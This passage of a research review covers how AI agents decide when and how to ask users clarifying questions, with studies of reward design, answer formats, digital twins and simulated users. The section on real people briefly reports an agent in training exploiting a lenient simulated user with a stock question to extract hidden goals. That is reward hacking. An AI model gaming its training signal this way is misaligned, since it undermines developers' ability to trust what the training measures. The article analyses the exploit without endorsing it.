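They could have rewarded CLARITI whenever the agent fixed the issue. But each set of questions would then have required a full run of the agent, of up to 30 steps, and a success would not have shown which question helped. They score the questions themselves instead:

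```
reward = ¼ × (share not already answered in the issue
            + share not generic or repetitive
            + share the user can answer
            + average importance of the information requested)
```

The checks run in this order, and a set of questions that fails any of them gets no reward. Otherwise the model could score well by asking for information already in the issue, such as the exit code of a build that "fails with exit code 1".

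Vijayvargiya and colleagues estimated the importance of different kinds of information by removing them from issues and recording how often the agent still succeeded. Error details had the strongest link with success, so questions about them have a weight of 0.340, compared with 0.065 for questions about outside references. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the ranking is tentative.

They also compared questions that users could answer with questions they could not. Good questions ask for something the user can see, copy or do:

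| Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|
| Share the stack trace (the program's record of where it failed) | What is the middleware execution order? |
| Which Python version? | What is the optimal version? |
| Provide a 10-line script demonstrating this | Describe your entire architecture |
| Run the tests and share the output | What would happen if you refactored? |

The next table gives results on 250 incomplete issues. The programming agent was the same throughout, and only the source of the questions changed.

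| Source of questions | Issues solved | Questions per issue | Answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | – | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 33.9% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 36.9% |
| CLARITI before reinforcement learning | 24.2% | 1.5 | 38.2% |
| CLARITI without the reward for answerability | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34.1% |
| CLARITI without the reward for importance | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39.0% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37.3% |
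| None needed, complete issue | 41.6% | – | – |

CLARITI recovered three quarters of the performance lost because of missing details. It led GPT-5 by only three issues, so the two performed about equally well, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. On one issue, GPT-5 asked only questions the user couldn't answer, while CLARITI asked none.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions are actively harmful because they clutter the agent's context. Their figures support this only loosely, since GPT-5 nano's questions were no more answerable than those of the version trained without that reward, but led to clearly more solved issues.

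Even CLARITI's questions were mostly unanswerable by this measure, which counts a question as answerable only if the complete issue contains the answer. A real user could often run a command and report something that isn't in the issue. Doing so might also take them an hour, and the reward doesn't account for that time.

### Information gain and request uncertainty

Deng and colleagues, whose method dates from June 2026, apply an idea close to CIGAsk's to agents that use tools. A small separate model reads the record after each tool call and decides whether to ask the user something. Ideally it would choose the question with the highest expected information gain, meaning the largest average reduction in uncertainty about the user's goal. That would require a calculation over every possible goal and reply, so they train the model with a score for the one reply it actually gets:

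```
reward = (1/L) × [ln P(goal | record, question, reply) − ln P(goal | record)]
```

L is the length of the written goal in tokens, the word fragments a model processes. Asking nothing scores zero, so a question is worth asking only if it improves the model's prediction of the goal.

In one example, a customer wants to exchange black sneakers for grey ones and settle the price difference with a particular gift card. If the model asks whether the customer still wants the grey pair, the customer says yes and the reward is −0.05. If it asks how the customer wants to pay, the customer names the gift card and the reward is 0.65.

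Deng and colleagues trained the small model only on retail tasks, then added it to agents built on five different language models and tested them on new retail tasks and on airline tasks. Average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions asked per task. Part of the benefit came from asking fewer questions. Before training, the small model asked 4.2 questions per task when added to one of these agents, and slightly lowered that agent's average success. After training, it asked 1.3 and raised the agent's average success from 15.4% to 17.8%. That agent solved only 18% of tasks even when the user explained everything at the start, so better questions could not have helped much more.

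*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, June 2026) uses a prompt, with no training, to help an agent decide when to ask. An agent may report low confidence because the task is hard or because the request is incomplete, and only an incomplete request calls for a question. The prompt therefore tells the agent to report two numbers at each step: its confidence in its next action, and its uncertainty about the request, from 0 (fully specified) to 1 (missing critical details). The agent must ask when its uncertainty about the request is 0.5 or higher.

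To test the prompt, Matsnev removed details from half of the tasks in two benchmarks. A shopping request might no longer specify a colour, and a household instruction might become "put a mug somewhere". The detection score, from 0 to 1, is high only if the agent catches most incomplete requests and most of its questions are warranted. Averaged over five language models, the score was 0.68 on the household tasks and 0.46 on the shopping tasks, compared with 0.39 and 0.18 for a prompt that asks for a single confidence number. The improvement was uneven, and GPT-5.1 still asked about only a tenth of the incomplete shopping requests.

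Agents with the new prompt had a slightly lower average success rate across all the benchmarks, 27.0% compared with 28.6% for the single-number prompt, although better questions should have raised it. Matsnev found failed runs in which the agent spent most of its reasoning on whether the request was complete and hardly any on what to do next. Deng and colleagues' method looks more useful for finishing tasks, because its reward depends on what the reply adds. Matsnev's is easier to adopt, since it works with any model that accepts a prompt, and it gives the person a reason for the question. Matsnev expects the separation to work better once developers train it into the model.

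### What Anthropic says about training Claude

Commercial developers also train their models to ask. Anthropic says it puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and reinforces the choice to pause instead of assuming. Claude's constitution, a document Anthropic uses to shape its behaviour, favours "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed" over acting on assumptions.

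The post does not include any of the training scenarios, explain how Anthropic scores a pause, or compare Claude before and after this training. It also doesn't say whether Claude loses reward for pausing when the instructions are clear. CIGAsk needed such a penalty, and Anthropic says it wants to avoid an agent that stops too often. As a sign of the training's effect, Anthropic reports that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. But complex tasks probably contain more gaps, so a model without the training might show the same pattern. Outsiders would find it hard to settle this because, as Anthropic notes, there is no standard way to compare how reliably agents reveal their uncertainty.

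### Real people, new tasks and unsettled preferences

The four studies with published results all used simulated users who had the missing information ready. A model can learn to exploit such a user during training. In Deng and colleagues' early runs, the simulated user answered "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" with the next part of its hidden goal, and the model soon asked little else. Deng and colleagues had to train it with a stricter user, who replied to such questions with "No, that's all."

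Real people also misread questions and give wrong answers. Li and colleagues found a hint of how this affects training when they replaced GPT-4o with a much weaker model as the simulated user. In a check of eight conversations, the weaker model's reply matched the user's intention only once. A CIGAsk model trained with it asked for clarification on 46.2% of ambiguous queries, compared with 87.3% when trained with GPT-4o, and its answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.677. Real users are surely more reliable than the weaker model, but the gains would probably still be smaller with them than with GPT-4o.

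The evidence on unfamiliar tasks is somewhat better. Deng and colleagues' model was not trained on airline tasks, yet it raised success on them by 5.4 percentage points, compared with 1.4 on retail tasks. There were only 50 airline tasks, so the gain is about three tasks per agent. CLARITI was tested on projects outside its training data, but the tasks were still software issues. CIGAsk asked for clarification on fewer than 10% of the questions in two general question sets it had not trained on, and it answered about as well as the original model. This suggests that the training did not make it ask indiscriminately.

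Preferences are the hardest case because CIGAsk's gain and Deng and colleagues' reward are both calculated using a correct answer. Deng and colleagues assume in their derivation that the user's intention is fixed before the question, but a traveller who has never weighed $300 against nine hours has no such intention. A developer could treat whatever the traveller eventually chooses as the correct answer, but then any question that got the traveller to commit to a choice would score well. A form that offered only "price" and "time" might score as well as one that let the traveller realise the trip wasn't worth taking.

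The reward for when to ask doesn't have this problem. It needs only a label marking the request as ambiguous, which someone can supply without knowing what the traveller would choose. With that reward and the one for the final answer, Li and colleagues' model asked for clarification on 76.3% of ambiguous queries. Developers could therefore probably train an agent to stop before choosing between price and time. Training it to word the question fairly would be harder, because they would first have to decide what counts as a good answer to an open preference.

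## Studies comparing fixed options with free-text answers

The form of an answer limits what a person can tell an agent, however good the question is. A person can give a structured response, by picking from set options or filling in typed fields, or an open-ended response in their own words.

Information theory sets an upper limit on what a menu can carry. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so a choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits:

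```
one question with four options:     log₂ 4 = 2 bits
four questions with four options:   4 × 2  = 8 bits (256 possible replies)
```

Claude Code's question tool can therefore collect at most 8 bits per call if each question allows a single choice. Predictable answers carry less information. If the agent is already 70% sure that the traveller will say "price" rather than "time", the reply carries 0.88 bits on average, and if it is 98% sure, only 0.14 bits. But bits don't measure what an answer is worth, and with the court hearing at risk, the 0.14-bit answer was worth 22 points.

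Free text has no such limit. Suppose that at each point in a sentence, one of 16 equally likely words could come next. Each word would carry 4 bits, so the eight words "cheapest, unless I would miss the opening talk" would carry 8 × 4 = 32 bits. Many of those bits make no difference to the agent, since "cheapest" and "the cheap one, please" lead to the same booking. The extra capacity matters when the person wants to give a reason, add a condition, or reject the question ("I may not go at all"), though the agent then has to work out what the sentence means.

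### The flight question asked both ways

Suppose the conference opens with a talk at 9:30 on Monday morning, and the ride from the airport takes 40 minutes. The agent finds three flights:

| Fare | Lands |
|---|---|
| $420 | Monday, 8:00 a.m. |
| $510 | Monday, 1:00 a.m. |
| $720 | Sunday, 11:00 p.m. |

The agent offers a menu with two options, "cheapest" and "fastest". Neither is accurate for a traveller who wants to save money but also wants to hear the talk. "Cheapest" gets them the $420 flight, and an hour's delay would make them late for the talk. "Fastest" costs $210 more than the middle flight, which would have suited them better. Either way, the agent doesn't learn that the talk matters.

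If the traveller can type "cheapest, unless I would miss the opening talk", the agent can look up when the talk starts. But it still doesn't know whether landing 90 minutes beforehand is early enough, or whether the traveller would want the next cheapest flight or the safest one if the cheapest is too risky. The free-text answer leaves the agent with less to guess, but it could still guess wrong.

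### Three kinds of question in GATE

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) compared several ways for a model to learn what a person wants. In their approach, generative active task elicitation (GATE), GPT-4 writes each question based on the person's earlier replies. In one version, it writes open questions, such as which hobbies someone enjoys and why. In another, it writes yes-or-no questions, such as "Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?" In a third, it makes up example cases for the person to judge, such as an article with a title and description.

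They tested these versions on three tasks: predicting which online articles someone would want to read, when they would consider it ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of text they would accept as email addresses. Each of the 388 participants did one task with one method for up to five minutes. Some wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead of answering questions, and in the article task, others labelled existing articles.

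Afterwards, each participant judged new cases, and GPT-4 used their earlier replies to predict the judgements. If the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. Methods also scored higher on the main measure if they improved the predictions quickly.

Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than the written paragraph in all three tasks, although the difference was not statistically significant for the bread question. Open questions worked particularly well for articles, where they clearly beat labelling existing articles. No kind of question was best in every task, and in the email task only the example cases significantly improved on predictions made with no information about the person. Participants generally found yes-or-no questions and example cases less mentally demanding than writing a paragraph.

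People also overestimated how much their paragraphs covered. In the article task, they rated the coverage at 5.3 out of 7 after writing, but at 3.9 after seeing the test cases. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". People can therefore state a rule that they don't follow in a specific case.

However, GATE compares types of question, and participants could type any answer they liked in every version. When asked whether they enjoyed articles about politics, one participant replied that they tried to avoid politics but sometimes liked to read about it. A menu with only "yes" and "no" would have lost that qualification. The good results for yes-or-no questions are therefore stronger evidence for asking narrow questions than for offering fixed options.

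### Speed, effort and control

*ProCompNav* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied a robot that must find one particular object among similar ones, such as the right cabinet in a house with several. In one experiment, 20 people looked at a picture of the target and answered the robot's questions, either by typing or by pressing "yes", "no" or "don't know". They took a median of 9.25 seconds to answer open questions and 2.69 seconds to answer yes-or-no questions, and all 20 preferred the yes-or-no questions. This fits Anthropic's impression that answering Claude's plain-text questions took longer than necessary.

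The robot also performed better with yes-or-no questions. It first collected about five candidates, then looked for a feature that only some of them had. Singling out one of five equally likely objects takes log₂ 5 = 2.3 bits, and the robot asked 2.2 or 2.3 questions on average. In one set of simulated homes, it found the target in 23.7% of attempts, compared with 10.5% for an earlier method that asked open questions about objects as it came across them. Part of the gain comes from choosing better questions, since the earlier method did not compare candidates before asking. Long answers from the simulated user also caused trouble because they could contradict each other. When asked four times about a picture frame near a desk, it described the frame as black, white, dark and white again.

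The target in these tests was a definite object. Yes-or-no questions work less well when an agent has to discover a whole set of preferences. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) compares ways to personalise assistive robots. Participants who chose between pairs of robot settings compared about 41 pairs before reaching the 30-minute limit, and the procedure caused severe fatigue. The two other methods took about four and six minutes. Each comparison provides at most one bit, so even 41 of them provide little more information than the flight sentence did under the assumption above.

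Typing does not always feel like more work either. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people described the feed they wanted either in an interview with a language model or through a structured manual process. The interview took longer, but mental demand and effort did not differ reliably. People in the manual group reported more time pressure and frustration, although both were low.

*If we misunderstand the client, we misspend 100 hours* (Paludan, Fredsgård and colleagues, 2025) came closest to isolating the effect of answer format. The researchers asked 50 people to play clients preparing to meet a graphic designer. Each person answered the same 17 questions in one of four versions of a tool, which differed in whether they offered choices and whether a conversational AI asked the questions. The versions with choices also let people write their own answers.

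With the AI, replies from the choice version were clearer than free-text replies by 0.36 points on a scale from 0 to 2. Without the AI, the reported differences imply a gap of only about 0.06. The benefit seems to come from options the AI wrote to fit earlier answers. But a reply scored highest for clarity if it had complete sentences and no significant grammatical errors, and a model's suggestions usually meet that standard. When a client clicks a well-written option, the reply gets a high score even if the option only roughly matches what they want.

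People rated the choice versions about half a point less dependable. One client found the tool "a bit too closed and mechanical" when the options didn't quite fit, and praised the button that let them describe something else. Clients felt equally prepared for the meeting with all four versions.

### Answers change when the options are listed

Survey researchers have compared fixed options with free-text answers for decades. *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis* (Schuman and Presser, 1977) reports experiments on national probability samples, which are drawn at random to represent a country's population. Some of the experiments compared open questions with closed ones that listed the answers. The format affected how many people gave each answer, and it could also change what a researcher would conclude about the link between answers and education. Schuman and Presser's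 *Experiments in Question Wording, Form, and Context in Attitude Surveys, 1971-1980* provides data from more than 200 experiments on question form, wording and context in 34 surveys.

A list probably changes answers by reminding people of things they would not have thought to mention and by implying that anything left off is irrelevant. A traveller might choose "lower emissions" from a menu but never bring it up unprompted. Another might care about the opening talk but assume it is irrelevant because the menu lists only price and time. People may also form a preference while answering, so neither format simply reveals an existing one. The link with education suggests that a menu could misrepresent some groups of users more than others, though none of these studies tested this with agents.

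Geer (1988), in *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?*, found that almost everyone answered open-ended questions in political surveys, and that the few who didn't seemed uninterested in the topic rather than unable to reply. This is some evidence against the worry that such questions measure how well people express themselves. Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, says closed questions dominate because of the cost of coding and analysing free text. A language model removes much of that cost, but it still has to interpret the text correctly.

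*Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026) reports how often an agent that searched clinical data needed healthcare professionals to clarify their questions. The agent needed clarification for 24.8% of the questions they wrote freely, compared with under 2% of fixed questions or questions the agent had suggested. The 42 exchanges that followed resolved all but two of the problems, 36 of them in a single round. The rate may differ when people are answering an agent's questions instead of asking their own, but these results suggest that free text often needs one follow-up question and seldom needs many.

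### Defaults, order and recommended options

A menu can also favour one of its options by pre-selecting it. A meta-analysis of 58 studies, with 73,675 participants, found that people are considerably more likely to end up with an option when it is pre-selected. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), which would raise an option's share from 50% to about 75%. Results varied widely, and not every study found a positive effect.

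The order of the options can matter too. Krosnick and Alwin (1987) proposed a theory to explain order effects, noting that researchers had documented many effects of question form but had no general theory for them. According to Paludan and colleagues, Krosnick has also argued that people answering surveys tend to settle for a good-enough reply because an accurate one takes more thought. Someone reading a menu this way might stop at the first acceptable option.

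An agent that recommends an option and lists it first gives people two reasons to choose it. Suppose half of all travellers would choose "price" and half "time" from a neutral menu. If the menu recommends "price", and half of the travellers who would have chosen "time" switch, 75% will click "price". Only two-thirds of them would have chosen it unprompted. On average, an answer now carries 0.31 bits of information about what the traveller would have chosen, down from one. A click on "time" is still strong evidence of the traveller's preference, because it goes against the recommendation.

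The real effect on an agent's menu may well be smaller. Defaults seem to work partly because people read them as advice and partly because changing them takes effort. Choosing a recommended option takes a click, the same as any other option, so mainly the influence of the advice remains. Recommendations can also be useful, for instance when the agent knows that one flight often runs late. The agent could then give the reason in the option's description and let the traveller weigh it.

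Even choosing between balanced options may make people less careful afterwards. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. Half first answered two questions from an AI assistant, each with two options that stated a benefit and a drawback. Everyone then read three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement.

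People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing a recommendation, while the others spent 81. They accepted 52% of the flawed recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% for the others. They were also more likely to accept a flaw if it concerned something the assistant had asked about (60%) than if it didn't (43%). A traveller who has just chosen "price" might similarly not notice that the cheap flight lands after the talk.

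Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the recommendations followed the preferences people had just given, while the other group got random recommendations. The group with random recommendations also accepted fewer correct ones, 61% compared with 76%. The experiment had no free-text version, so the effect may come from answering questions in general rather than from menus. Either way, the agent should check its result against every requirement, including those it didn't ask about.

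### Matching the format to the gap

A typed field works best for a value such as a date or a spending limit, because the person already knows the answer, the software can check its form, and there is no list of options that might omit it. Whether people type such answers or pick them from a list seems to make little difference. In a salary survey of about 12,800 people, half typed their details into open boxes and half used drop-down menus, and the two groups reported average working weeks of 41.1 and 41.2 hours, respectively.

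When an agent asks about a preference and knows the realistic alternatives, such as an aisle or a window seat, a short menu is quick and easy. The menu needs a free-text option in case the agent is wrong about the alternatives. In the clinical study, people took up only 60 of the 183 follow-up questions the agent suggested. When the agent doesn't know the alternatives, it should ask an open question.

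A priority is harder to capture, because it usually depends on amounts and has exceptions. The question "Price or time?" leaves out how much money and how many hours are involved. GATE's email example suggests that an abstract rule in the person's own words isn't fully reliable either. The agent can do better by showing specific flights with their fares and arrival times, and inviting the traveller to add a condition. None of these studies varied only the reply format and then checked which format better predicted what people wanted, so this advice is based on combined evidence from different experiments.

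A mixed format can also show whether the person has a preference at all. In a simulated shopping task described in *Beyond expert users* (2026), people answered questions about ten features of a sweater. For each feature, they could type an answer, look at examples, read a short explanation, or say "I don't care". The researchers treated a typed answer or "I don't care" as a settled preference, and gave people who asked for examples or an explanation another chance to answer. A menu of materials would have recorded a choice from everyone, including people who didn't yet know how the materials differed. Effortmark's *Book review* (2011), drawing on Schuman and Presser's survey experiments, similarly advises offering "don't know" when the aim is to collect informed opinions.

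The same review recommends starting with open questions, and an agent can follow one with a yes-or-no question in the same conversation. After reading "cheapest, unless I would miss the opening talk", it could ask, "The $420 flight lands 90 minutes before the talk. Would you pay $90 more to land at 1 a.m.?" The traveller can answer with one click, and although the reply carries at most one bit, it settles the booking. The agent could write this question only because the traveller had mentioned the talk.

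## Studies of how well a model can answer for a person

The best argument for auto-answers is that a model that knew the traveller well enough could predict the click and skip the question about the $420 flight. An agent that has read years of someone's email and bookings may know how much time they like to leave before a talk. People also describe their own preferences badly, so a prediction based on their past behaviour might serve them better than a hurried instruction.

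Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested this idea with 267 people. Their motivating example is a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover. In the experiment, each person chose between two lotteries 13 times, then wrote instructions for an agent that would make similar choices for them. Claude Opus 4.5 then predicted the person's next 13 choices. It got 74% right when it had the earlier choices and 71% when it had the instructions. Two earlier choices were enough for it to match the accuracy it reached with the instructions. When people had to choose which version would act for them, they picked the more accurate one no more often than chance.

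So a short record of choices can be more useful than a written brief. But random guessing would get 50% right, and the new lotteries closely resembled the old ones, whereas an agent often asks about decisions it has never seen the person make. A score of 74% also doesn't show whether the model had learned the person's own preferences or only what most people choose.

### Matching the average and matching the person

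Suppose five travellers can each pay $300 more to avoid nine extra hours of travel. The table shows the most each would pay, along with two models' guesses.

| Traveller | Would pay | Model 1 guesses | Model 2 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $50 | $400 | $500 |
| Ben | $100 | $400 | $1,000 |
| Chloe | $350 | $400 | $50 |
| David | $500 | $400 | $100 |
| Eva | $1,000 | $400 | $350 |
| Average | $400 | $400 | $400 |

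Model 1 gets the average exactly right but every person's answer wrong. It books the fast flight for everyone, which is a mistake for Ana and Ben. Model 2 looks more realistic because its guesses match both the average and the spread of the real answers. But it assigns those guesses to the wrong people, and it books the wrong flight for everyone except Eva.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, distinguish three things a model can match: the average answer to each question, the spread of answers, and each person's departure from the average. Only the last helps an agent that acts for one traveller. They reviewed 52 empirical papers that used models as stand-ins for people, and 35 of them checked only the averages. Six compared predictions with each participant's own answers, but none of the six reported whether the model predicted better than a single guess used for everyone.

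*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) used European Social Survey data and found that simulated respondents could help rank countries by their average answers on some topics. They did not support predictions about individuals, because most of the agreement between simulated and real answers came from the country label.

### Simulations built from two-hour interviews

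A model might answer more accurately if it knew more about a person than their country or age. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. The participants then completed surveys and economic games, and repeated them two weeks later.

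For each participant, a model read the interview, the survey answers or both, and predicted answers it had not seen. The researchers removed survey questions that overlapped too closely with the interview. The results below come from a revised version of the paper, which uses Claude Opus 5.5. They cover 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes. The last column shows each score divided by 79.5%, the rate at which people repeated their own answers.

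| Source of the prediction | Correct answers | Relative to the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| The commonest answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The original version of the study became known for its 85% figure, which is a ratio like those in the last column, not the share of answers the model got right. The ratio also makes any method look better than it is, since giving everyone the most common answer scores 75%. A fairer measure is the share of the gap between that baseline and the person's own consistency that the model closes. The model closed half of the gap with interviews, and two thirds with interviews and surveys.

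Most of that gain doesn't require a two-hour interview. When Park and colleagues removed 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The interviews contained explicit answers to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. An agent with a long record of someone's conversations could probably fill in much of the missing information in the same way.

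The extra information did not help predict choices in the economic games, in which people divided or risked real money. No version of the simulation predicted these choices more closely than the average choice did. Park and colleagues link this to the model's tendency to choose more rationally than people do. A choice between $300 and nine hours is arguably closer to these games than to a question about confidence in Congress.

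### Digital twins

A digital twin is a model that simulates a particular person from their data. Toubia and colleagues built Twin-2K-500, a public dataset for making digital twins, from about 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning and economic preferences. On held-back questions, the twins matched people's answers 88% as accurately as people matched their own answers when asked again.

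Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), a team that includes Toubia, then gave the twins a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job, and put the same questions to the twins. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale. Correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers had twins that also did, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect one).

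| Source of the prediction | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model with demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Digital twin with all the data | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The twins' accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers. Giving the model more than 500 of a person's answers raised its accuracy by only 0.014 over its score with none. The correlation improved more, but it was still only 0.197, which means the twins' answers accounted for about 4% of the differences between people (0.197² ≈ 0.039).

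The twins were also too alike. Their answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average a twin's answers were closer to those of the model with no personal data than to those of its own human. The personal data moved each twin's answers in roughly the right direction, but not far enough. An agent with this fault would detect that one traveller cares more than most about arriving early, but still book something close to what it books for everyone.

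In August 2026, Ahn and colleagues reanalysed these studies and two other datasets. In all four, the average of everyone else's answers predicted a person's answer better than the model did, by a small margin of 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. The comparison is slightly unfair to the model, because an agent with a new question doesn't know how other people would answer it. The model is still useful because it can roughly estimate that average without a survey.

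Changes in people's own answers explain only part of these weak results. In Twin-2K-500, participants answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart. Ahn and colleagues estimate that 61% of the variation around the average answer was stable and 39% was noise. Nearly all the stable part came from preferences on particular questions, as when someone likes jazz and dislikes cilantro, rather than from a general habit of answering high or low. The model recovered about a tenth of these specific preferences, while the person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%.

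This is good evidence for preferring a pre-supplied answer to a prediction. Even a month-old "aisle seat" entry in a settings file should be a far better guide than a model's inference from the traveller's personality. But the record has to concern the question at hand. The model recovered a good deal of what was particular to the person on questions about support for public policies, where knowing one opinion helps a lot in predicting another, but almost nothing on the other questions.

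Training GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers did not solve the problem. Its predictions then had nearly the same spread as the human answers, but it recovered less than half as much of the specific preferences as the version without this training. The training made it behave less like Model 1 in the table and more like Model 2. A simple statistical method extracted about two to three times as much from the same records as the model did, but only because it could also learn from other people's answers to the question, so better twins seem possible where such answers exist.

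Questions that people answer inconsistently also tend to be hard for the model. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) found a correlation of 0.64 between inconsistency and difficulty across 68 questions. So models may be least reliable on the priorities a person hasn't settled.

### Choosing for people and predicting what they do

An agent has to choose things for people, which is different from predicting what they say in surveys. In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) had GPT-based agents and 348 people pick films, books or podcasts from the same catalogue. An agent with no personal data chose items that were far more popular than the ones people chose. An agent with a summary of the person's ChatGPT history avoided this but kept choosing the same kind of thing, so its choices were less varied than the person's,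 even though each one might have been a sensible guess. The study measured popularity and variety, not how often people would have accepted the agent's choices.

In *Words or Deeds?*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared models' predictions with decisions that had consequences in a game. Forty-two people played repeated rounds against five AI agents. In each round, a player could talk to the agent before deciding whether to cooperate with it or take advantage of it. Eight models then predicted each decision from the player's record, with or without the conversation.

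In rounds where players had said what they would do, giving the models the conversation raised overall accuracy only from 73% to 74%. Accuracy rose from 76% to 95% when players kept their word, but fell from 65% to 17% when they broke it. Players in this game could gain by misleading the agent, whereas a traveller has no such motive with their own booking agent. But a traveller's old statements are still a bad guide once they change their mind, and an overall score wouldn't show how badly the model serves such travellers.

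### Simulated users and real ones

Most experiments on whether agents ask or guess use a model to play the person. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested this practice on 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a standard benchmark. They replaced the simulated customer with 451 real people and kept the agent the same. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real people and in up to 77.8% of those with simulated customers.

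The simulated customers were easier to deal with than real ones. They gave more details at once, stayed polite, and seldom complained when something went wrong. A real customer might write only that they need help with a return, leaving the agent to find out which one. More capable models were not reliably more realistic, and a prompt based on the study's findings made one simulator less realistic overall.

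In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that the same agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Across six levels of task difficulty, the agent's success rate with simulated customers differed from its rate with human participants by an average of 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The study used only 18 tasks, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain, but a simulator that imitates some groups less accurately than others can hide how an agent performs for those groups.

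The participants in both studies were acting out an assigned goal, so they had no reason to give up on it. Chen (2026, *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Of these conversations, 793 ended in a payment. Chen gave a simulator each conversation up to a certain point, had it write the customer's next message, and compared that with the customer's actual message.

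The simulator imitated eventual buyers almost perfectly, but it understated resistance among people who did not buy. Resistance appeared in 25.1% of their real messages and 13.5% of the simulated ones. Simulated customers kept weighing the offer when real ones said they were busy and stopped replying. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest mostly made it worse at imitating buyers. A model that answers for a traveller could have the same bias and keep comparing flights after the traveller no longer wants to go.

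This suggests that the gains measured in the experiments on asking are somewhat too high, because real people may answer half of a question or ignore it. Comparisons between two agents tested with the same simulator should be more reliable than the size of the gain, but they could also mislead if one agent copes better with impatient people. Zhou and colleagues suggest running the full set of tasks with simulators and a smaller set with people, to see whether the agents rank in the same order.

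### Relatives who answer for patients

Doctors have long relied on people to answer for others, as an auto-answer does. When a patient cannot speak, a relative often has to choose the treatment the patient would have chosen. Relatives may have known the patient for decades, so their accuracy gives an idea of how well personal knowledge lets someone answer for another person.

In 2006, Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies of how accurately relatives predict which treatments a patient would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains that patients said whether they would want treatments such as resuscitation in hypothetical situations, and their relatives independently predicted the answers. Across 2,595 pairs, relatives were right 68% of the time. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*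 reports that they did not do significantly better when the patient had chosen them as a surrogate or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

Relatives can predict patients' answers with high accuracy and still have little insight into what each patient wants. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and relatives considered whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. Relatives predicted the patient's answer correctly in 96% of cases. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always said "yes" would have been right in 97.5% of cases. Relatives identified only one of the five patients who would have refused it.

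In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, software that would use a survey of many people about treatments to infer what an incapacitated patient probably wants, based on details such as age, education and religion. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, propose a version that uses a language model trained on the patient's own data.

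The case for such software is that it only has to be more accurate than relatives, who are right 68% of the time. It could also relieve relatives of some of the distress of deciding alone. The objection to the first proposal is that a patient's treatment should follow from their own values, not from what people of their age and religion tend to want. A model trained on the patient's own writing would partly answer this objection. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* rejects this personalised version too, while *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* replies to the published criticisms and concludes that they don't rule out developing it. The personalised version is still a proposal, and the results from digital twins suggest that personal data may add less than supporters hope.

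*Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates what the patient would have chosen from whether that choice should determine their care, much as one might separate information from authority. Relatives seem to make the same distinction. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made decisions for a patient supported the idea of a predictor, but they wanted to keep making the decisions themselves, and some feared that hospitals would use the predictor to deny expensive care.

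### What accuracy would be enough

Comparing the value of an answer with the cost of asking also gives the accuracy that a guess needs. Let p be the chance that the guess is right, L the loss from a wrong guess, and c the cost of asking. If the person's answer would be correct, guessing is better when

```
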